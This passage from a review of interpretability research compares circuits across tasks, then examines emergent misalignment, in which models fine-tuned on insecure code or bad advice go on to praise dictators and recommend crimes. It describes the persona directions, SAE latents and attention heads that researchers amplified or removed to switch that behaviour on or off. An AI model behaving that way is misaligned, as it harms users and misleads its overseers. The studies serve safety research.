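In a later study, *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) found much less overlap between cyclic tasks. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on nine tasks involving cycles such as months, weekdays, clock positions and musical notes. Each question required a shift of one or two steps forwards or backwards. Seven tasks passed checks on accuracy and circular structure. For each of these, they looked for the smallest set of MLP neurons in layer 20 that kept at least 80% of the MLP block's contribution to the right answer.

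The median Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.122. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 22% of their neurons. This overlap is closer to what Li and Subramani found for unrelated tasks (at most 0.19) than to the overlap in Llama.

Desai and Pendharkar then tested whether activations from one task could do the work of another. To carry weekday activations into a month question, for example, they followed four steps:

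1. They measured how strongly the model preferred the right month to the best wrong one.
2. They set the neurons in the weekday circuit to zero, which weakened that preference.
3. They filled the same neurons with activations from a weekday question at a similar point in its cycle.
4. They calculated how much of the lost preference came back.

The restoration score is

R = (patched − ablated) / (intact − ablated)

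where each term is the strength of the preference. A score of 1 means full repair and 0 means none. Averaged over 42 ordered pairs of tasks, activations from a question with the same shift scored 0.651 higher than activations from one with a different shift. The 95% confidence interval was 0.474 to 0.838. So an activation for "one step forward" in the weekday task helps with "one step forward" in the month task, and one for "two steps back" helps much less.

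The figure is the average gap between the scores of matched activations and activations for the wrong shift, so it doesn't mean that matched activations repaired 65% of the damage. Activations for the wrong shift may push the model towards a wrong answer, which would make their score negative and widen the gap. Two other controls used activations from the opposite side of the cycle and random neurons, respectively. The average advantage of matched activations across all three controls was only 0.252, so their advantage over these two must have averaged only about 0.05. The activations may therefore carry the size and direction of the shift, but it is unclear how much of this is specific to the circuits.

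### How different neurons can do the same job

Two tasks can share a function without sharing neurons because an MLP block sums its neurons' outputs. Suppose two neurons both write the direction for "one step forward", and the month task activates one while the weekday task activates the other. The two circuits then share no neurons, giving a Jaccard index of 0, but later layers receive the same vector and can process it the same way.

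Desai and Pendharkar's experiment doesn't quite establish this. They put the weekday activations into the weekday circuit's neurons while the model answered a month question, and counted only cases in which removing those neurons had weakened the right answer. The month task therefore used at least some of the weekday circuit's neurons, possibly including many that the search had left out of the month circuit. So low overlap between the circuits doesn't mean that the two tasks use different neurons.

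*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It tested three models that accept both images and text on the same tasks in both forms, such as the sum "56 + 14" given as text or as a picture of the text. The circuit for each form consisted of attention heads and MLP neurons at particular positions in the prompt. On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their parts.

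The researchers then exchanged sections of the two circuits. After correction for chance, the sections that process the question overlapped by only 12%, and those that produce the answer by 38%. Exchanging either barely affected how well the circuits reproduced the models' behaviour. Exchanging the sections that process the image or text reduced performance to the level of random components. So different parts did the same job in processing the question and producing the answer, but not in processing the image or text.

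Two circuits can also overlap substantially without each working well on the other's task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, ran GPT-2 Small's circuits on each other's tasks. The circuit for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, and the circuit for matching capitals to countries had a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, where 1 matches the performance of that task's own circuit, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. They suggest that the category circuit transfers better because it is much larger.

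### Possible reasons for the contrast

Different rules for choosing neurons could account for much of the difference between Llama and Qwen. Feucht and colleagues kept every neuron whose output passed a threshold, while Desai and Pendharkar kept the smallest set that was good enough. Suppose ten interchangeable neurons serve both tasks and any five are enough. The first rule would select all ten for each task. The second would select five for each, and the two sets would typically share only two or three neurons.

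All seven small circuits met the 80% requirement on the prompts used to select them, but only three still met it on new prompts. Some of the neurons that differ between tasks may therefore reflect the wording of the questions.

The tasks also differed. Feucht and colleagues used forward offsets of up to 48 hours, which favour a general method of addition. Desai and Pendharkar used shifts of one or two steps and stated the order of each cycle in the prompt. A model could answer such questions without adding, by looking up the next or previous item, perhaps with something like a successor head. Desai and Pendharkar searched only MLP neurons in one layer, so they would have missed such a head.

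Their own results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are inconclusive because only ten comparisons between tasks met their criteria. They also searched layer 14, but in Feucht and colleagues' account, the offset doesn't reach the last token until around layer 15, and the 28 neurons are in layer 18.

The models may also differ. When Merullo and colleagues did a preliminary check of their name and colour tasks in larger versions of GPT-2, the two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Qwen may likewise divide work between its neurons differently from Llama. Running both searches on layer 18 of Llama, with the same questions, would show how much of the contrast comes from the method.

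## Different methods aimed at the same concept or behaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They found that it then misbehaved when answering questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators and recommending crimes, and they named this effect emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it. Other teams later produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports.

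Several groups then searched such models for the cause, with different questions and tools. However, most published comparisons vary the model's training data, and few vary the method.

### Four ways of searching for the cause

To study how misaligned models represent misalignment, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned answers, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that adding this direction to the ordinary model made it misaligned. Removing it from many different misaligned models made them better aligned.

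Wang and colleagues at OpenAI asked which concepts fine-tuning strengthens. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose on 44 test prompts, steered the model with 1,000 candidates, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

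Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) started from character traits instead of misaligned models. Their method automatically generates prompts that elicit a trait, such as evil, and prompts that elicit its opposite. A persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two sets of prompts.

A crosscoder resembles an SAE, but it learns one list of latents for two models at once. If a and b are the activations before and after fine-tuning, it computes a single set of strengths z and rebuilds each activation with a separate dictionary:

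a ≈ W_base z  and  b ≈ W_ft z

A latent whose directions have similar lengths in both dictionaries belongs to both models, while unequal lengths suggest that fine-tuning changed its role. Narrow fine-tuning changes activations only slightly, so an ordinary crosscoder can reconstruct them well and still miss the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term to the training loss:

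‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z′‖²

Here z′ leaves out the latents reserved for what the models share, so the remaining latents have to account for the difference. In Llama and Qwen models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the method found one latent that controlled misaligned answers and another that controlled refusals. Amplifying the misalignment latent also made the original models misaligned. No latent stood out in a comparison of two identical copies of Llama.

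### Models trained on different kinds of bad advice

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets and computed a mean-difference direction for harmful answers in each resulting model. The directions from the medical, financial and sports models had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 with one another, compared with about zero for unrelated directions. The legal and security directions had a cosine of 0.81 with each other and 0.70 to 0.72 with the medical direction. Classifiers trained to recognise harmful answers in one model did better than chance on every other model.

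The models described themselves very differently, though. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system, then asked which it resembled more. The medical, financial and sports models chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of cases. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one, although the security and legal models gave harmful answers about as often as the first group. In every model, the direction for harmful answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for describing itself as misaligned. A team studying harmful answers and a team studying self-descriptions would therefore report different directions for "the misaligned persona", and both could be right.

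The SAE results also recurred across different training data. Wang and colleagues found that they could identify the most relevant latents by comparing GPT-4o with just one misaligned version. The change in the toxic persona latent separated all their aligned models from their misaligned ones. But some models trained on ordinary human-written data also gave misaligned answers, often incoherent ones, even though that latent was not very active. The researchers think these models show a different effect.

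Comparing only directions of the same rank can miss a match when methods rank similar directions differently. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extracted the main directions of activation change for insecure code and for toxic text. The top direction for toxic text closely resembled the second direction for code.

### A persona subspace that existed before the bad training

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) tested whether a search that starts from character descriptions would find something that bad training depends on. Nadaf ran each response through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the words of the response were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the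 speaker.

Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions in each of four domains, including code and sports. The subspaces spanned by these directions had an average overlap of 0.513 between domains, where 1 means identical subspaces and random subspaces would score 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801, but the common persona subspace had an overlap of only 0.182 with the common style subspace, so the persona directions don't seem to be mainly about style.

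Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the model's activations throughout training on bad advice. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing a random subspace with the same number of directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, with almost no loss of coherence. Adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

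This is good evidence that two different starting points led to related parts of the model, because Nadaf fixed the subspace before looking at any misaligned model. But the subspace may contain more than broad misalignment. With it removed, the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, so it may have lost the ability to learn to act as a bad adviser at all. Removing the subspace only after training, when the model was already misaligned, reduced misalignment by 36%, so the subspace doesn't account for all of it.

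Nadaf also compared three models trained separately on medical, financial and sports advice. Their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights.

### The same attention heads

Similar directions could still come from different components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads responsible for misalignment in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, again trained on medical, financial and sports advice. They computed a mean-difference direction for each version from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then patched one head at a time from the misaligned version into the original model and measured how far the residual stream at layer 23 turned towards that direction.

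Three heads appeared in the top five for all three versions. If each top five had been drawn at random from the 368 heads tested, the chance of all three lists sharing even one head would have been about one in a thousand. All the top heads were in layers 17 to 22, just before the layer where the researchers measured the effect, but three shared heads would be unlikely even if the lists had been drawn at random from only the 96 heads in those layers.

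To test whether the heads mattered, the researchers replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model while that version wrote its answers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No heads replaced | Top five replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
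| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three common heads between versions. The swapped outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. This is evidence that the heads function similarly in each version.

The experiment used only nine test prompts, and all the fixed answers came from the medical model. The replacement test used all five heads, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the three shared heads. The three versions also started from the same weights, so the agreement shows that different training data changed one network in similar places, not that another network would use corresponding heads.

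### A closest match with a cosine of 0.17

In a rare direct comparison of two methods on one model, Kassem and colleagues computed persona directions for a Qwen 2.5 7B model trained on risky financial advice, using Chen and colleagues' method. They then compared these directions with every latent in their own crosscoder. The latent that controlled misalignment was the closest match, but its cosine similarity was only 0.171 with a toxic persona direction and 0.175 with a refusal persona direction.

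The cosine of 0.175 is higher than chance would produce, since the best of 17,920 random directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine of about 0.07. But it is far below the 0.7 that most SAE studies require for a match, and it means that only about 3% of the persona vector's squared length lies along the latent. The latent also matched the toxic and refusal directions about equally well, so the comparison doesn't identify which persona it represents.

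Kassem and colleagues suggest that their latent combines several misaligned behaviours, while persona vectors are more specific. They note that earlier work found latents with cosines approaching 0.4. A direction made by adding n perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine of 1/√n with each of them, so combination alone would explain the lower figure of 0.175 only in the extreme case where the latent combined about 33 such directions. When the researchers trained a dictionary more than six times as large, it contained about six related latents for harmful behaviours, each of which could steer the model. Comparing those latents with the persona vectors would test the explanation.

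### Why two directions can steer alike and point apart

Later layers don't respond equally to every direction. For a small change δ in the activations, the change in the output is roughly Jδ, where the matrix J describes how strongly the output responds to each direction. If n is a direction to which the output doesn't respond, then Jn = 0 and

J(d + n) = Jd

so d and d + n steer the model in the same way. Suppose that d = (1, 0) and that the output ignores the second coordinate. The vector (1, 5.7) then has the same effect as d, although the cosine between them is only 0.17. If the researcher first scales both vectors to length one, the second needs about 5.8 times the steering strength to match the first. A large difference in the strength required is therefore a clue that one direction includes a lot that the behaviour doesn't need.

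*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, across two language models and five traits, adding perpendicular components to a steering vector or extracting it in another way produced directions with indistinguishable effects on the model's behaviour. The paper concludes that successful steering doesn't show that a vector represents a particular concept. The vectors could still share a mechanism, because they may differ only in components that don't affect behaviour.

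Two vectors may also affect different mechanisms that a coarse test can't separate. All ten of Wang and colleagues' latents raised GPT-4o's misalignment score, and their directions were similar but clearly distinct. On a wider set of prompts, the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. The misalignment score alone did not show this difference. Comparing the kinds of answers each direction produces is a stronger test than counting the bad ones.

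### Ordinary concepts

Emergent misalignment is an unusual behaviour, so it helps to know whether methods agree on everyday concepts. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested several methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. They took the concepts from the labels of public SAE latents and had a language model write texts with and without each concept.

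The detection score in the table is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so random guessing would get 0.5. The steering score ranges from 0 to 2 and is higher when answers express the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
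| SAE latent with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean-difference directions detected concepts as well as the probes did but steered the model more than twice as well. Wu and colleagues gave every vector the same length and tuned the steering strength separately for each method and concept, so the gap suggests that the two methods often found different directions even from the same texts.

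The difference between averages and a probe can give different directions even when both methods work correctly. For example, a concept might raise the first coordinate of an activation, while unrelated noise adds the same amount to the first and second coordinates. The difference between averages is (1, 0), which is the change that the concept causes. A probe detects the concept better with (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate cancels the noise. The cosine between the two directions is 0.71. But adding the probe's direction to the activation also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept does not affect.

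Labels were part of the problem for the SAEs, as they were for the coffee latents in Llama. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers ignored the labels and chose the latent that best separated the example texts. However, choosing latents this way didn't improve steering.

### How many examples a direction needs

Even one method can return different directions if it has too few examples. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, October 2026) computed mean-difference vectors for 1,036 concepts related to AI safety. Language models wrote 1,000 stories expressing each concept and 1,000 matched stories expressing an opposite.

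Vectors computed from only eight stories on each side detected the concept in new stories with a median score of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. But two vectors computed from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. Vectors computed from two halves of the full set of stories had a similarity of 0.994 to 0.995.

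A simple model of sampling error explains most of this. Suppose each vector is the true difference, with squared length S, plus independent error with squared length N/n, where n is the number of stories on each side. The expected cosine between two such vectors is about

S / (S + N/n)

A cosine of 0.43 at eight stories implies that N is about 10.6 times S, which predicts the observed cosine of 0.92 at 128 stories. Each eight-story vector would have a cosine of √0.43, or about 0.66, with the true difference. That can be close enough to detect a concept even when two estimates look like poor matches for each other.

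Error of this kind may also lower the cosines between directions from different misaligned models. To find how high those cosines could be, researchers could split each model's answers in half and compute a direction from each half. If a model's two directions had a cosine of only 0.85, then 0.81 between two models would be almost as high as possible.

A vector can have a high split-half score without representing the intended concept. Both halves use the same opposite, which Scherbakov and colleagues stress helps to define the direction. A vector for honesty as opposed to deception may differ from one for honesty about one's limits as opposed to overclaiming. Both halves also come from the same story-writing procedure, so they would share any of its quirks. To check for this, the researchers computed vectors from one language model's stories and tested them on another's, with detection scores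 of 0.993 to 0.998. They also found real conversations or web texts that fitted every concept. These checks make it unlikely that a quirk of one story-writer explains the results, but the researchers caution that a related concept can still produce a strong reading.

### Agreement that common choices can produce

The four studies of emergent misalignment (Kassem and colleagues; Nadaf; Haseeb and Tahir; Weckauff and colleagues) also overlap, since all used medical, financial and sports advice from the same earlier project, mostly in Qwen 2.5 models. If those datasets have something else in common, such as a confident tone, researchers could mistake it for misalignment in all four studies. Weckauff and colleagues reduce this risk by including three other kinds of training data.

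Studies also share test prompts. Wang and colleagues took their 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tries to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking selected latents, used the same 44 to find its latents. Latents that respond to something peculiar to those prompts could therefore turn up in both searches. *BLOCK-EM* evaluated the final models on separate prompts, which tests whether blocking works beyond the original 44 but doesn't make the two searches independent.

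Researchers may also select features because earlier work led them to expect them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranked SAE latents by how much fine-tuning changed them and took the top 200 in each direction for each domain. It then selected latents by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mentioned jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation or sarcasm, partly because Wang and colleagues had found such latents. Because the selection favoured sarcasm, finding it again is weak confirmation of the earlier result.

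Methods with different names can also use the same calculation. Mean-difference directions, persona vectors and Nadaf's subspace all start by subtracting activations under one condition from activations under another. Haseeb and Tahir searched for heads rather than directions, but they ranked the heads by their effect on a mean-difference direction. They acknowledge that this direction may partly reflect style, in which case their heads could too. Nadaf's design guards against one version of this problem by keeping the words identical in both conditions.

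Kassem and colleagues compared two methods with less in common, so close agreement would have been stronger evidence of a shared feature. Their crosscoder doesn't need answers labelled as harmful, and it found much the same latents when the researchers left out the fine-tuning data. A persona vector, by contrast, starts from a trait the researcher has already named. Both methods identified directions related to misalignment, but the cosine similarity between those directions was 0.17, too low to treat them as the same unit.

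## Experiments comparing neurons, learned features and other units

Two studies of the same behaviour can also report different parts because one describes it in neurons and the other in SAE latents. Researchers have therefore tested whether one kind of unit suits networks better than the rest by comparing how easily people can describe the units, how few of them a circuit needs, how strongly they affect the output and whether they reappear in other networks.

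### Neurons and random directions

In the early 2010s, a common way to interpret a neuron in an image classifier was to look at the images that activated it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tried the same thing with random directions. Writing φ(x) for a layer's activations on image x, they looked for the images with the highest value of

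φ(x) · v

where v was either the axis of one neuron or a random direction. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for a neuron shared a visible property, such as a diagonal stroke, but so did the top images for a random direction. They got a similar result with photographs in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and not in individual neurons.

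Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter test. They assembled images with labels showing where each of 1,197 concepts appears, including colours, textures, objects and parts of objects. The neurons they studied respond separately at each location in an image, so the researchers could compare where a neuron fires with where a concept appears:

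1. They set a threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of locations.
2. They marked the regions above the threshold in every image.
3. They computed the Jaccard index between these regions and the labelled regions for each concept.
4. They counted the neuron as a detector of its best-matching concept if the index was above 0.04.

They then rotated the 256 axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer at random and repeated the count. The rotated axes detected 80% fewer distinct concepts, and smaller rotations reduced the number less.

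The rotation removed no information. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the upper layers of a similar AlexNet and reached an accuracy of 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Accuracy fell when Brown and colleagues rotated layers, but Zhou, Bau and colleagues applied the rotation after the nonlinear function, so the next layer could learn to undo it.

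The findings of 2013 and 2017 are compatible because the 2013 test used only the few images that activated each unit most strongly. Szegedy and colleagues noted that such images don't explain what happens on other inputs. Suppose a collection has 10,000 image regions, 300 of which show heads, and the threshold selects each unit's top 50 regions. If 40 of a neuron's 50 regions show heads, including its ten strongest, its Jaccard index is 40/310, or 0.13. If a random direction's ten strongest regions show heads but its other 40 don't, its index is 10/340, or 0.03. Someone who looked only at the top ten would call both head detectors, but only the neuron exceeds the limit of 0.04. Zhou and colleagues found real cases like this, including a combination of neurons whose top images consistently showed heads but which matched heads less well over the whole collection.

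Neurons therefore describe this layer better than random directions, although the experiment didn't compare them with directions learned from data. Their advantage depends on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet with batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's activations during training, even though its accuracy was slightly higher. They suspect this step makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

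### Evidence for learned features

Anthropic's case for learned features began with a small language model that had one layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues first tried to get neurons that each responded to a single concept by training models with sparse activations, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, so they turned to SAEs. One of the team rated the interpretability of 162 neurons and SAE latents, using examples from across their range of activation, and found the latents substantially easier to interpret, according to *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), a later study of image models.

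*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, made the comparison in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus wrote descriptions of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used each description to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents. The latents also responded more specifically to what their descriptions named.

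These scores favour units that fire in few contexts, and SAE training penalises latents for firing, so SAEs have an advantage. The scores also do not measure whether the network uses the units. The experiments on untrained transformers showed that latents can score well even when the network has learned nothing.

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE latents with MLP neurons in a study of how language models recall facts. The latents had a stronger influence on whether the model produced a fact, and they separated related facts from unrelated ones more clearly. Editing latents also worked better than editing neurons for erasing private information from a model.

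*The Knowledge Microscope* first compared SAEs with several other ways to find directions, and SAEs did best. In Gemma-2 9B, SAE latents scored about 0.78 for their effect on the model's probabilities and 0.64 for interpretability. These were roughly 1.3 and 2 times the scores of the best alternative, independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. This is better evidence for SAEs than descriptions alone, but it concerns one kind of behaviour. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, casts doubt on whether SAEs help isolate causal variables that researchers already know.

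In image models, directions found without an SAE can explain the network better than neurons do. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared AlexNet's most important neurons with the most important principal components of its activations. A small number of components captured much of the variation and strongly affected the network's output. People in a user study also found the components easier to interpret than the neurons.

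This doesn't contradict the rotation test, even though both studies used AlexNet. Principal components are directions fitted to the activations, while Bau and colleagues' rotated axes were random. Bau and colleagues also looked for detectors along all 256 axes, whereas the other study compared the most important units.

*Local vs distributed representations* tested 560 people on units from ResNet50, another image classifier. Each person saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. The units included 80 neurons. For each neuron, the researchers also took the 300 images that activated it most, split the layer's activations on those images into a few non-negative patterns, and kept the pattern that was most often the strongest.

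People chose correctly more often for these patterns than for neurons, especially in the deepest layers. One possible reason was that the two sets of nine images often showed different subjects. If only the second set contained monkeys, people could reject a picture of a monkey without working out what the unit responds to. A second experiment therefore matched the subjects of the two sets as closely as possible. In a separate test, setting a pattern to zero lowered the network's score for the image's class more than setting a neuron to zero did.

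The human experiments have the same weakness as the 2013 test, which is that the images come from the top of each unit's range. The selection also favours the patterns, because the researchers fitted the patterns to the images and kept the most common one, but used the neurons as they were. Removing a pattern that spans many neurons may also simply remove more of the activation than removing a single neuron would.

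### Neuron circuits as small as latent circuits

Many researchers preferred to build circuits from SAE features because neuron circuits seemed far too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that much of the difference in size came from how earlier studies had defined and scored neurons.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". The score for each prompt was the gap between the model's preference for the right form and the wrong one. To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activation and computed

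faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with no units) / (score of the whole model − score with no units)

Here "no units" means that every unit is set to its average activation. They also computed a measure they call completeness by replacing the first term with the score from keeping everything except the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because the circuit alone scores the same as the full model, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model scores the same as no units.

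The first change was to measure neurons before the down-projection, the matrix that shrinks an MLP block's long vector back to the size of the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the block's output. Each output coordinate mixes contributions from all the neurons, and no nonlinear function singles out these coordinates. One active neuron can therefore change thousands of them, and a circuit built from coordinates needs most of them to capture that neuron's effect. Circuits built from activations before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than those built from the block's output.

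SAE latents still had a slight advantage, which disappeared when Arora and colleagues changed the scoring method. The usual method, integrated gradients, required ten backward passes through the network in their experiments. RelP requires one. For each prompt, RelP replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same output on that prompt. It then scores each neuron as

[v(x) − v(x′)] × g

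where v(x) and v(x′) are the neuron's activations on the two prompts of a pair, and g is the gradient of the answer's score through the simplified network.

This helps, for example, with the function inside Llama's MLP blocks, which multiplies an input z by σ(z), a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. The result reaches its minimum of −0.28 at z = −1.28, where the slope is zero. An ordinary gradient can't pass back through the step at that point, even though the step affects the output. RelP treats σ(z) as a constant, here 0.22, so the signal passes back multiplied by 0.22. Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging gradients over several points.

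RelP also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals together. Otherwise each signal would get credit for the whole product, and the total credit would be twice what it should be.

With both changes, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, similar to the number of SAE latents needed. Arora and colleagues ran these final tests on the original network, not the simplified one. They got similar results when they searched without paired prompts, which matters because most behaviours don't have a neat opposite for each prompt.

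This result removes one argument for SAEs, but the main experiments cover simple sentences and one public collection of SAEs, Llama Scope. The researchers report that results for two Gemma 2 models, with the Gemma Scope SAEs, support the same conclusion. Li and Subramani, however, found that latent circuits in Gemma-2-2B needed only about a tenth as many units as neuron circuits, so whether neurons match SAE latents may depend on the task or the SAE. They also found that few neurons recur across examples of a task, which can be true even if the circuit for the whole dataset is small.

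### Dallas, Texas and Austin in neurons

Arora and colleagues also repeated a case that Lindsey and colleagues had studied with cross-layer transcoders. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas can get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin without writing down the middle step. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the search returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues used automatic descriptions of the neurons to pick out 23 and sort them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same six groups in a different model with different units.

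The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For the state group, the top answer stayed the same. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

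The steering results are stronger evidence than the matching categories, because the researchers already knew which categories to look for and left out 234 of the 257 neurons. Some descriptions also fit their neurons loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". Still, finding the circuit didn't require training an extra network, and anyone who downloads the model can examine the same 23 neurons.

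### Latents that are close to neurons

Some latents are close copies of neurons. One test in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used two SAEs with 262,144 latents each, trained from different seeds on the output of one MLP block in Gemma 3 4B. A latent counted as neuron-like if its encoder and decoder directions both had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.5 with the same neuron's output direction.

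Neuron-like latents made up only 4.39% of all latents but accounted for 19.2% of latent activity. In the other SAE, 83.4% of them recurred, compared with 1.20% of other latents. A latent counted as recurring if a single latent in the other SAE matched both its directions with a cosine above 0.7. The table gives these results as counts per 10,000 latents.

| Type of latent | Number | Recur in the other SAE |
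|---|---|---|
| Neuron-like | 439 | 366 |
| Other | 9,561 | 115 |
| Total | 10,000 | 481 |

About three quarters of the latents that recurred were versions of neurons. When SAEs like these agree, they have mostly recovered units that could be observed without training an SAE. The researchers report the same pattern in transcoders. Latents that recur in the residual stream may have another explanation, since the stream's axes don't correspond to neurons.

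Whether a method finds neurons also depends on which activations it is given. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model designed so that each MLP block's output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. An SAE was trained on the output alone, so these vectors had to be recovered from their sums, while a transcoder was also given the block's input. The average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest latents was 52.6% higher for the transcoder than for the SAE. This is a useful check because the correct units are known, though the model's design guarantees that they are neurons.

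### Components of the weights

SAEs and transcoders describe activations, but the network computes with its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up the weights themselves in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method writes each weight matrix W as

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece of this sum, called a subcomponent, measures how far an incoming vector extends along V_c and writes a proportional amount along U_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can handle features in superposition.

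The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Removing the unneeded pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the output much. A second optimiser searches for the combinations of removals that change the output most, and the pieces are trained to keep even those changes small.

This last requirement discourages splitting one mechanism into many narrow versions. Suppose the method made ten near-copies of a mechanism and marked only one as necessary on each input. The output would be right with the other nine removed but far too large with some of them left on, so the decomposition would fail the test.

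The experiments support this reasoning. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many weight pieces available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used more latents as their dictionaries grew. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents, 57% of the latents in use had more than one match in a transcoder eight times as large. The corresponding figure for weight pieces was 2.7%.

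In the layer studied, every piece that determines where heads attend was also spread across more than one head. One piece responds to the word "it" and another to punctuation and spaces. If this holds in larger models, describing a circuit as a list of whole heads may divide the computation in the wrong places.

However, different seeds give different pieces. The table shows the mean maximum cosine between two runs.

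| Unit | Trained to match | Cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Weight piece, writing direction U | the model's output | 0.48 |
| Weight piece, reading direction V | the model's output | 0.52 |
| Whole weight piece | the model's output | 0.28 |
| Transcoder latent | the model's output | 0.44 |
| Transcoder latent | each layer's activations | 0.81 |

The figure for whole pieces is low because the cosine between two pieces is the cosine between their writing directions times the cosine between their reading directions. Multiplying the two averages gives about 0.25. All three figures for weight pieces are well above their starting values of about 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole pieces, so training makes the runs more alike. But a transcoder trained in the usual way, to match activations, is much more repeatable.

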